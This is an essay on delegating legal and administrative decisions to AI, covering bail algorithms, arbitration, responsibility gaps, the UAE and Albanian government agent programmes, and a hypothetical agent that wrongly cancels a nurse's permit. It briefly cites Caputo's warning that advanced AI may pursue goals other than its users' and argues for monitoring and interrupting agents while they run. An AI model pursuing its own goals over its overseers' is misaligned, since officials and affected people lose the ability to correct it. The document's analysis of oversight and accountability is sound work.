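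AI could also repeat a single bias in every case. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements by a hypothetical murder defendant, written in either African American English or standard American English. The models proposed the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with standard American English, though nobody had mentioned race. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) found that leading models sometimes picked different winners when asked the same legal question twice. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a court would have to check this on its own cases. Such checks are at least easier to run on a model than on a judge, because a court can give a model the same file a thousand times and change only the defendant's dialect.

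### When the parties choose a machine

The question of constitutional office does not arise in arbitration, because private parties agree on who will settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began to offer an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The AI summarises the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs, so a person still takes formal responsibility. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator in a domestic case.

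An arbitrator may leave a decision to AI only if the parties have agreed to that as well as to arbitration. In 2025 a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to write it. If this is true, he did not get the decision-maker he had agreed to.

Two building firms with lawyers can reasonably choose a cheap decision next month over a careful one next year. They risk more than they would in court, because judges generally overturn arbitration awards only for defects such as corruption or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, not for ordinary mistakes of law. Consent means less when a phone company puts an arbitration clause in its standard terms. Satterthwaite objects to requiring people with small claims to give up a human judge, and a customer who must accept the clause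 to get a phone is in a similar position. A benefit claimant has no choice, because only one agency pays the benefit.

### Would an appeal be enough?

A common compromise is to let AI decide small cases if the loser can appeal to a human judge. Suppose AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong, and one in five of the people it wrongs appeals and wins. Appeals then correct 100 mistakes and leave 400. If human judges got 800 of those claims wrong, the same rate of successful appeals would leave 640, so a more accurate AI could still do less harm. But this also depends on who doesn't appeal, because if they are mostly people who are ill, have moved or read the language poorly, the mistakes become permanent for those least able to bear them.

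Estonia's payment orders show how this can happen even with an unusually generous right to object. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded the procedure didn't suit consumer credit, because lenders weren't following the rules on responsible lending. A borrower who doesn't know those rules has no reason to object, so no judge examines whether the lender broke them. The procedure relies on the debtor to spot the problem, and it would have this weakness whether an official or a computer issued the order.

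An appeal protects people better if it costs nothing, needs no reasons and stops the decision from taking effect. The appeal judge should also start from the evidence rather than the machine's draft, because people readily accept a machine's output. These conditions reduce the savings. If each of the 10,000 claims takes a judge an hour and 30% of losers appeal, judges still spend 3,000 hours on the appeals, 7,000 fewer than before. Debtors who only want more time will also appeal.

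For an undisputed bill, such an appeal is probably enough. It isn't enough for prison, deportation or the removal of a child, where even a few weeks under a wrong decision can do harm that a later ruling can't undo. For cases between these extremes, a court would also need to check decisions nobody appealed. If a judge decided a random 300 of the 10,000 claims afresh, she could expect to find about 15 mistakes. She could then see whether they mainly affected one group, and the court's president would have to explain why the court was still using the system.

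## Is it ever right to let a machine decide when no one will choose the outcome?

The court's president might reasonably explain that the system gets fewer cases wrong than the judges did. If that is true, insisting that a human judge choose each result means that more people lose money or freedom they should have kept. Supporters of delegation think this harm is often too great to accept. Critics reply that even an accurate decision can wrong someone if nobody can explain or defend it.

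### The luck of the judge

Supporters of letting a machine decide first point out how inconsistent human decisions are. TRAC, a research organisation at Syracuse University, publishes the asylum records of individual American immigration judges. Over the six years to August 2025, the share of cases in which judges at the San Francisco immigration court granted asylum ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap, since an applicant's nationality and access to a lawyer affect the result. But in Miami, Colombian applicants had an 88% chance of asylum with one judge and a 5% chance with another.

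Human decision-makers also produce outcomes that nobody chose. Evan Brown, a lawyer in Minnesota, represented two relatives whose asylum cases had very similar facts. According to Star Tribune's *For immigrants seeking asylum in Minnesota, success depends partly on which judge*, one won before a judge who approved 30% of applications, and the other lost before a judge who approved 11%. Each judge chose a ruling and could give reasons for it, but nobody chose that one relative should win and the other lose, because that depended partly on which judge each of them got.

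A single model would treat the two relatives alike, but it might treat both wrongly. The national asylum approval rate fell from 48.1% in fiscal year 2023 to 8.8% in the first half of fiscal 2026, according to Dawn's *US asylum approval rate falls to lowest in a decade*. The fall began under President Biden, and stricter readings of asylum law explain part of it. The judges have also changed. TRAC's figures, reported in Chinese in World Journal's *全美增26名移民法官 4人派紐約…庇護拒絕率升33個百分點*, show that 279 immigration judges left or lost their jobs in fiscal 2025 and 2026, nearly 40% of the number serving beforehand. Among 130 judges who stayed, TRAC found that three quarters refused asylum more often in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points.

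Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, argued that a wide range of approval rates is "what independent adjudication looks like" (Singh, 2026, *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced*). He has a point, because a government that wants fewer approvals has to replace or frighten hundreds of judges, but it could reset a model in an afternoon. Still, the judges' independence is little comfort to the relative who lost, and it only slowed the fall in approvals.

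### The New York bail study

Inconsistency among judges doesn't prove that a machine would do better. The best-known attempt to show that it would is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues. They studied New York City, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Using cases from 2008 to 2013, they trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. It used facts on file, such as the charge and past convictions, and combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones.

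Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man for something the file doesn't show, such as threats he made in the courtroom, so the researchers couldn't assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. Instead, they relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random and that some judges were stricter than others.

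Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the 90 the lenient judges released, whose later behaviour is on record, and have the algorithm jail the ten with the highest predicted risk. They compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it made a better choice of whom to jail than the strict judges did.

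The judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants. Stricter judges jailed more people, but the extra defendants they jailed came from every level of risk. They could have had the same effect on crime with about half as many extra detentions if they had jailed the riskiest defendants instead.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and judges, reports published estimates that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant missing a court date. Even a model that only imitated the judges did better than they did, which suggests that inconsistency caused many of their errors.

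These gains came from a simulation. The researchers had to guess how defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released, and they tried several assumptions. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what the judges wanted to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct, and that letting an algorithm make the decisions where those errors occurred would improve results. Whether it should make every decision depended on how bad one thinks jailing someone is compared with a missed court date.

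### What happened in real courts

Courts have mostly used algorithms as advisers, with much less impressive results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw a recommendation based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and 25% when they had, but seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

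The recommendation alone would have done worse than the judges, largely because it called for cash bail from people who would have behaved if released without it. This doesn't contradict the New York estimates, which were for a more complex algorithm. A language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested also did worse than the judges, but it dates from 2024 or earlier.

A study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city had results more favourable to the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that judges wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points,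 or 15%.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They paid more attention to information it didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health and finances. The weaker judges gave weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. Removing all discretion would therefore improve on most of these judges' decisions but lose the better decisions of the best judges. The court could instead let judges override the algorithm only if their past overrides had turned out well.

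Judges also care about things other than accuracy. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's risk scores produced no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, because judges often departed from the recommendations. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a simulation in which judges always followed the recommendations led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. Some of the departures, such as leniency towards young offenders, may have been based on what judges thought people deserved rather than on risk.

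A change in Kentucky suggests that fear of blame can distort decisions. Judges there could already see each defendant's risk level, but from June 2011 the state also recommended that they not demand money bail if the risk was low or moderate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases, even though it gave judges no new information about the defendants. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant offends. The data fit this explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, judges had been jailing some people to protect themselves from blame, since the public notices a release that goes wrong but rarely a needless detention, and holding someone responsible for every outcome can make some outcomes worse.

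The tools in these courts were mostly simple scores, so the trials can't show what current AI could do with a whole case file. They show that a tool that predicts well on paper may change little when judges are free to ignore it. Supporters of full delegation can use that as an argument for removing the judge from the decision.

### Coglianese and Lehr on American law

A government also needs the legal power to hand decisions over to a machine. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American administrative law could accommodate machine learning, even where no official takes part in individual decisions.

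Coglianese and Lehr began with delegation. Congress must give an agency an intelligible principle to follow, and a learning algorithm can't run until somebody has stated its goal mathematically, which makes the goal more definite than those in most statutes. Courts are wary of handing public power to private parties because those parties have their own interests, but Coglianese and Lehr thought an algorithm was more like a measuring instrument. On due process, they pointed out that courts applying the *Mathews* test consider the risk of error, which favours an accurate algorithm. On discrimination, the Constitution mainly forbids intentional unequal treatment, which would be hard to show if the agency only wanted accurate predictions. An agency can give reasons for its decisions by disclosing the algorithm's goal, data and test results, and judges reviewing a technical choice seldom ask for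 much more.

A programmer has to put numbers on an agency's goals, which a caseworker may never do. Suppose an agency thinks that wrongly stopping an entitled person's payment is three times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled. The algorithm should then stop a payment only if the chance that the claimant isn't entitled is above 75%. At 75%, the expected harm is the same either way, because stopping the payment carries a 25% chance of the mistake that counts three times, while continuing it carries a 75% chance of the mistake that counts once.

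This improves answerability, because anyone who learns the ratio can argue with it, but it weakens the comparison with a measuring instrument, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on a judgment about how bad it is to go without rent money. Few statutes contain such a ratio, so agency staff would be making policy when they picked one, and Citron's case for public comment would apply to their choice.

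The law and the technology have both changed since 2017. As Caputo notes, the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies on the meaning of the statutes they administer, so an agency can't count on deference if the goal in its code rests on a doubtful reading of the statute. Caputo also warns that advanced AI may pursue something other than what its users want. An AI agent that did so would be harder to describe as a mere instrument. Caputo adds that some decisions should perhaps always be made by humans.

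Coglianese and Lehr make a good case that an accurate and well-tested system could be lawful. Michigan's MiDAS was neither accurate nor well tested, and its victims still needed years in court to get their money.

### Danaher on tragic choices

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, offers a moral reason to delegate a decision to a machine even if it is no more accurate than people. This reason applies to tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and a person must fail one of them. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator faces such a choice.

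Danaher argues that a doctor who chooses well between two patients can still feel that she failed the one she didn't save. Some philosophers think the conflict disappears once she works out which patient to save, but Danaher, borrowing from the philosopher Bernard Williams, compares moral conflicts to conflicts between desires rather than beliefs. A man who thinks he got married on a Friday drops that belief when he learns it was a Saturday. But if he chooses a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, he may still want New York.

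People facing a hard choice can pretend that there is no conflict, make the choice and live with it, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on often just moves the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Machines, at least at present, feel no distress, so Danaher thinks delegating to one can reduce the moral and psychological burden. But this works only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result, because blaming whoever delegated the choice would return the burden to that person.

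Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, denies that the burden can go away. He argues that if hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are just as responsible when they have a machine divide it. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice wouldn't be. For example, two farmers who send a dispute over a field to an arbitrator aren't responsible for where the arbitrator draws the boundary. The comparison doesn't help the managers much, because the farmers hand their dispute to someone who has to answer for the ruling, while the managers would be handing over the job the hospital employs them to do.

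Another objection is that programming a machine makes a tragic choice more obvious, because someone has to write down how much one value counts against another. Danaher accepts that this can happen, but replies that designers could build a system that hides how it weighs those values. In a public hospital, this seems to get the priorities backwards, since patients would lose the chance to object so that managers could feel less troubled. Danaher does want open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and suggests a public insurance fund for people the machine harms.

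Most benefit decisions aren't tragic. They depend on facts, such as a claimant's income, and an official who decides correctly fails nobody. The tragic choices come earlier, when a government decides how to divide its money between disabled people and poor families.

### The benefits office where nobody did wrong

Mainz and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on tragic choices. They imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who gets financial aid, and that knows both would make the same number and kinds of mistakes. If officials decide, each wrongful refusal harms a claimant and makes an official responsible for a wrong. That is bad for the official, who may feel guilty or lose her job. If the AI decides, claimants suffer the same harm but no official has done wrong. So the government has some reason to choose the AI, assuming that this really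 does leave a responsibility gap.

Mainz and colleagues add that being responsible for a wrong is bad for a person even if it has no further consequences for them. They imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of the two attacked and the other defended herself, but nobody will ever know who did which. The parent would still hope, for Anna's sake, that Anna wasn't the attacker.

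This is a modest conclusion, since they don't claim that gaps in responsibility are harmless and they allow that it may be best to avoid them in most real cases. They also discuss the objection that automation stops officials from being responsible for doing right, and answer it with a calculation. Suppose a right decision adds 10 points to the value of an official's life and a wrong one takes away 10. If officials get only four in ten decisions right, each decision is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 points on average, and a machine, which scores zero, is better.

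The same calculation favours people in any competent office. If officials get 95% of decisions right, each decision is worth an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points. The machine would come out ahead only if a wrong decision counted more than 19 times as much as a right one. Mainz and colleagues think that wrongs weigh more than rights, which is plausible, but they give no reason to think the difference is that large. Many mistakes also aren't wrongdoing. An official who refuses a claim after carefully reading a misleading document has little to feel guilty about, and managers who blame her anyway could stop doing so.

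Their argument is also about the official's life, but the claimant has the most at stake. The argument becomes much stronger if the AI makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 500 of 10,000 claimants and the AI would wrongly refuse 300. With the AI, 200 fewer people would go without money they need. It is hard to justify to those 200 that they should have gone without it so that all 500 could have an official to blame. The other 300 would still need an explanation and their money, and the office can provide both even if nobody is to blame.

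### What the governed are owed

Danaher himself had earlier argued, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), that good results aren't enough. He used "algocracy" to mean government by systems in which algorithms gather the information and shape or make the decisions. He adapted the philosopher David Estlund's argument against rule by those who know best, which is that even if experts would decide better, people can reasonably ask why that gives the experts a right to be obeyed. In Danaher's version, public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand the reasons for them. Algorithms too complex for that threaten legitimacy even when they work well. He doubted that human review or greater transparency would fully solve the problem, and recognised that giving up the algorithms would mean giving up their benefits.

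One reply to Danaher is that most citizens accept a central bank's decisions, though few can follow its reasoning. But a parliament can summon the bank's governor to explain those decisions, and other economists can say where the bank went wrong. Danaher's argument therefore works best against systems that not even experts can question.

It also counts against part of what Danaher wrote in 2022, when he was willing to accept opaque systems for tragic choices such as dividing a health budget. In those choices, the facts don't settle the answer and people's values conflict, so citizens have an especially strong claim to a say.

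In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues that those who govern by algorithm must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to use that power at all. Members of the community must be able to find out whether these conditions are met, so those in power must be able to explain their decisions and the systems behind them.

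Since Lazar thinks they owe this explanation to the whole community, it can't consist only of private letters to the people who lost. The agency that suspended 2,000 claimants would have to say publicly why it ranks people, why it stops payments before checking claims, and how many suspended claimants turn out to be entitled to payment. It could do this even if nobody understood how the model works internally. Each claimant would still need a more specific explanation, because she can't learn from an error rate what to correct.

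### Why people accept lotteries

Governments already use some procedures in which nobody chooses the outcome. English schools with too many applicants may fill places by lottery, and many countries select jurors at random. People may still think a school lottery is fair because someone can explain to a child who lost why there was a lottery, even though no one can explain why another child won. England's admissions code requires schools to publish how the draw will work, give priority to children in care, and have someone independent of the school supervise the draw.

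Lotteries can go wrong, and people can find out when they do. In the early 1990s, the federal court in Hartford, Connecticut, was calling no jurors from the city because a computer program had read the "d" at the end of "Hartford" as a code for "deceased". Nobody had meant to exclude the city, which had many Black and Hispanic residents. But the law required jurors to come from a fair cross-section of the community, so defence lawyers had grounds to challenge the jury pool, and in 1992 a judge ruled it unlawful.

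The comparison suggests five conditions for accepting a result that nobody chose:

| Condition | School or jury lottery | Score that stops benefit payments |
|---|---|---|
| The people in it have equal claims | Yes, once priority groups are set apart | No, some are entitled and some aren't |
| A body that must answer for the procedure chose it openly beforehand | Yes, in law or published rules | Only if the agency discloses the score and the cutoff |
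| Outsiders can check that it worked as described | Yes, by watching the draw or examining the pool | Only with test results and stored records |
| The same people don't keep losing | Yes, if each draw is separate | Often not, since the same facts give the same score |
| Someone has to put a faulty result right | Yes, by correcting the pool or drawing again | Only if appeals are quick and lead to changes in the model |

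The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If the agency checked a random 2% of its 100,000 claimants each year, a particular person's chance of being picked three years running would be 1 in 125,000, so this would probably happen to one person at most. A score could pick the same 2,000 people every year. An honest claimant who scored high because she moves house often would be checked every year, and by other agencies too if they bought the same model.

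Letting a process decide, so that no one chooses the outcome, is easiest to justify when the people affected have equal claims. Danaher discusses three sailors on a sinking raft that can carry only two. Drawing lots is acceptable because none of them has a better claim to live, and it spares everyone a judgement about whose life is worth more. Where claims differ, he thinks people want a decision that weighs them, and he sees this as an advantage of AI over a lottery. But unlike a fair draw, a system that weighs claims can weigh them wrongly, so it must also be right at least as often as the people it replaces, including for the groups whose claims are hardest for it to assess.

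A housing agency with 500 cheap flats and 4,000 families in equal need could defend allocating the flats by lottery, but not using a lottery to decide which families were in need. If an untested score wrongly ruled out a family, that family would be worse off than one that lost the lottery, because it would never have had a chance of getting a flat.

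## Who answers when AI agents run whole government services?

An AI agent carries out a whole procedure without anyone approving each step, whereas a school lottery or a risk score produces one result that somebody can examine afterwards. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have made the boldest announcements about agents in government, but the systems they have running are more modest.

### Half a government in two years

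In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The state news agency, WAM, quotes him in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026) as promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers and heads of agencies partly on how quickly they make the change.

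The first four agents, launched in May, mostly help staff. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one supports purchasing teams, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for employees who deal with the public, and one manages IT services. As described, none of them refuses anyone a permit or a benefit. The minister in charge of the project said his own ministry was running about 140 AI assistants (WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026)).

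Much of the work since then has been preparation. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 officials attended a workshop in August to launch the project's strategic track, under the slogan "Human leads, AI enables". By late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Seventeen partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, have joined the platform (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The cabinet ministry and the Presidential Court have set a higher target of 75% (Zawya, *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*).

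Whether the UAE reaches its 50% target will depend on which services it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, an executive at a finance company, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the target is achievable if it includes services in which AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The UAE could count an assistant that drafts minutes and an agent that cancels trading licences as one converted service each, even though cancelling a licence could put someone out of business.

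### Albania's minister for tenders

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI "minister" that was supposed to make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella, which had the face and voice of the actress Anila Bisha, was already a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal.

Diella never legally joined the cabinet. The German broadcaster DW reports that it was missing from the list of ministers the president approved, and that Article 2 of the decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* also concluded that Diella was "not really part of the government". The decree makes Rama answerable for the system's existence, but it is less clear whether he would have to explain why a particular company lost a tender.

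So far the question hasn't come up, because Diella's role in tenders is still mostly a plan. In November 2026 it presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will manage a file on each company so that bidders don't have to collect their own paperwork. A second assistant, called Gjoni, is due to join it. This work is useful but clerical, and falls far short of awarding contracts as a minister.

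Diella's first serious legal dispute has been over the use of Bisha's face. Bisha says she agreed to the use of her image only on e-Albania, under a contract that ended in December 2025. She sued the Council of Ministers, Rama, a private company and the state's IT agency, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. A court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead (Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026)). Bisha could easily identify whom to sue because people had decided to use her face, but a company that lost a tender after an agent had compared forty bids might find that harder.

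Rama doesn't claim that Diella can be responsible. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility, and that there must be "a name that can be called to answer" behind every public decision (translated from Zëri's *Rama*, 2026). The difficulty is making sure that the named person can give an answer.

### A permit cancelled in five reasonable steps

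Suppose an immigration office uses an agent to check every year whether 100,000 permit holders still have the jobs their permits depend on. One permit holder is a nurse whose hospital has merged with another and now pays taxes under a new number, which the agent doesn't have.

| Day | What the agent does | What someone checking only this step would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for tax payments by the nurse's employer and finds none since March | A correct search under the number on her permit |
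| 1 | Concludes that she has probably lost her job | A plausible inference from the missing payments |
| 2 | Sends a question to her account on the government portal | A clear and polite letter |
| 16 | Finds no reply and cancels the permit | The office's own 14-day rule |
| 16 | Informs the hospital and the border police | An accurate notice of a cancelled permit |

The nurse rarely looks at the portal, so she finds out when the hospital suspends her. A reviewer who saw only the final notice would have had little reason to stop it, because the mistake had happened fifteen days earlier and every later step followed from it.

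Checking each step separately would also take too long. If the agent takes 20 steps per permit and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 18% of cases will contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. Spending half a minute on each of the two million steps would take ten officials a full year, and as the table shows, they might still miss the error.

Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that oversight of agents has to shift from judging finished outputs to monitoring the process and interrupting it as it runs. That would have worked in this example. The hospital employs 200 nurses on permits, and the agent was about to cancel all the permits on the same day. Anyone watching the daily total of cancellations would have noticed, even though the pattern wasn't visible in any single file.

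Little research has examined how well such monitoring works in government. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025. They expected agents to be underrepresented in this sample because such systems only began to emerge in 2023. In 41% of the papers, they found conclusions broader than the systems studied could support. They also report that no existing test accurately measures how well agents do administrative work. Much of the evidence on public-sector AI concerns risk scores and may therefore be a poor guide to agents.

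### The Accountability Horizon

Agents also revive the worry that nobody can foresee enough to be responsible for what happens. According to the theorem by Tibebu and Shemtaga, discussed earlier, nobody can in loops of people and agents that pass a limit called the Accountability Horizon. Suppose the permit agent passes doubtful cases to a second agent, which writes to the permit holders. An official rules on the complaints, and the first agent adjusts its searches to her rulings, which makes a loop with three members.

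For each agent, the theorem multiplies two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does something its supervisor would have been unlikely to choose. The second is how much of what the agent believes she couldn't have worked out from her own information. Λ (lambda) is the lowest result among the agents in the loop. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can be responsible for them.
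2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because every prediction depends on an agent that is partly unpredictable. Responsibility can't exceed foresight, so no member's share can be larger than this.
3. The shares of *n* members therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ). If that is less than 1, some of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The limit is Λ = 1 − 1/*n*, or about 0.67 for a loop of three. If the two agents score 0.9 and 0.8, Λ is 0.72, which is above the limit. Each member can then bear at most 28% of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 84%, and at least 16% is left unassigned.

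The proof assumes that the loop settles into a stable pattern and that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would do and its own policy. If there is no loop, the limit doesn't apply, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga give the example of elected officials who review every AI draft before acting, while the AI gets no feedback from them in the same round of decisions. The immigration office could similarly prevent the agent from adjusting to the official's rulings until somebody had tested the change. The agent would improve more slowly, but the official would know what she was supervising.

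Few useful agents are likely to exceed the limit. Under the theorem's definition, an agent that acts alone but does what an experienced official would have done has almost no autonomy. For a loop of three to exceed the limit, both agents would have to spend more than two thirds of the time doing things their supervisor was unlikely to choose. An office should switch off such agents regardless of the theorem. Tibebu and Shemtaga made up the numbers in their worked examples and leave measuring real systems to later research.

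The cap also limits responsibility more than ordinary morality does. A head of permits who knows that the agent wrongly cancels about one permit in 500 can foresee only a 0.2% chance that it will harm this nurse. But she can also expect about 200 mistakes in total, and she is responsible for accepting them, like the manager who suspended 2,000 claimants.

A less obvious problem with the theorem is that it lets AI agents bear some of the responsibility. If Λ is 0.6, the loop is below the limit and the shares can add up to 100%. But the official can bear at most 40%, so the two agents must bear at least 60%. Anyone who thinks machines can't be responsible will find a gap here too, even though the loop is below the limit.

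A government can still avoid the impossibility by giving up one of the theorem's requirements, and the best one to give up depends on the kind of responsibility. For liability, it can drop the rule that nobody is responsible for more than they could foresee, because a state can pay for harm it didn't expect. For accountability, it can drop the rule that a person must have contributed to the outcome, since ministers already answer for mistakes they had no part in. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if a contribution by the group as a whole is enough. For blame, it should drop the requirement that the shares add up to 100%, because reaching that total would mean blaming people for things they couldn't have known. None of these changes gets the nurse her permit back, because that depends on what the office has arranged in advance.

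### Someone who agrees to answer

Before the launch, the head of permits could publicly declare that she will answer for whatever the agent does. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes by saying that they take responsibility for it, either before or after the harm happens. He compares this to the way a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it.

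Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that military commanders should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for what autonomous weapons do. Kiener rejected this and argued only that people can take on answerability. His view is more plausible, because a declaration can oblige the head of permits to explain what happened, much as a promise would, but it can't make her guilty of something she couldn't have foreseen.

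The nurse would then have a person to write to. The declaration is very easy to make, but it is worth little if the head of permits can't find out why the agent cancelled the permit. If she also has no power to stop the agent or change the 14-day rule, her declaration makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she doesn't control. Offices could easily misuse the idea by making junior staff sign such declarations as a condition of employment, and a promise made under such pressure carries much less moral weight.

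Rama is a better candidate to answer for Diella than most officials, because he chose it and could withdraw it. But a politician's willingness to answer gives people little protection if it lasts only while it is convenient, so parliament or a court must be able to require answers.

### Responsibility without fault

If the tax authority had changed how it recorded mergers only that week and told nobody, no one at the office would be to blame. The people who built and launched the agent would still be in a different position from strangers who read about the case in a newspaper. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a similar point about a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Others will try to comfort the driver, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander.

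Trystan Goetze applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Mind the Gap* (2022), which argues that computing professionals are "morally entangled" with the systems they make and ought to take responsibility for harm from those systems even when they aren't at fault. Parents do something similar when a small child breaks a neighbour's window. In the permit case, the developers would apologise to the nurse, help restore her permit and look for other people the agent had misjudged. The same reasoning plausibly applies to the office that bought the agent.

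This creates a duty to respond and put things right, without assigning blame. It would help in the many cases where investigating fault would take months but the person harmed needs a remedy sooner, such as a nurse who needs her job back this week. But nobody can enforce an attitude, and each developer on a team of 60 may feel that somebody else is more entangled.

Apologies may also create scapegoats, since people often hear them as confessions. Organisations know this, and their lawyers may advise staff to say nothing. Legislation can reduce the problem. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence.

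### Making the state pay

Under strict liability, the state would compensate the nurse if she proved that the cancellation was wrong and showed what she lost because of it. She would not have to show that anyone was careless.

French administrative law has long required the state to compensate people for some harms even when no one was at fault. In 1895 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on the case of a worker named Cames, whose hand was injured by a piece of metal at a state arsenal. Neither he nor the state was at fault, but the court held that the state should compensate him because he had been hurt in its service. Much the same argument applies to AI agents. The public benefits from cheaper administration, so it is unfair to make the people harmed by an agent's mistakes bear the whole loss.

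Strict liability works even above the Accountability Horizon, because it doesn't depend on what anyone could foresee. It also removes the excuse that the machine acted independently, and it doesn't require making the machine a legal person.

Its effect on the office's behaviour is less certain. If the 200 nurses lose an average of €5,000 each, the state owes them €1 million. But if the agent saves the office €3 million a year in salaries, the office may accept the compensation as an expense and leave the agent unchanged. If the finance ministry pays, the office loses nothing. The money should therefore come from the budget of the office that runs the agent, which can try to recover part of it from the vendor.

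Even then, strict liability only provides compensation. It is unlikely to create a scapegoat, since nobody has to be found at fault, but it can leave people who were at fault unidentified, as Michigan's settlement over MiDAS did. Money is also a poor remedy when an agent's mistake gets someone deported and separated from their children.

### A record of every step

To explain the cancellation, the office needs to know what the agent did. A good log would contain each search, the data it returned, the version of the agent, and the rule the agent applied at each step. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, point out that digital systems are not guaranteed to keep such records or protect them from later changes. Offices have to ask for these records when they buy a system.

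The agent's written reasons aren't enough, because they may not be the real ones. But an official can test an explanation by running the case again with one fact changed. If the agent leaves the permit in place when she enters the hospital's new tax number, she has found the cause, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

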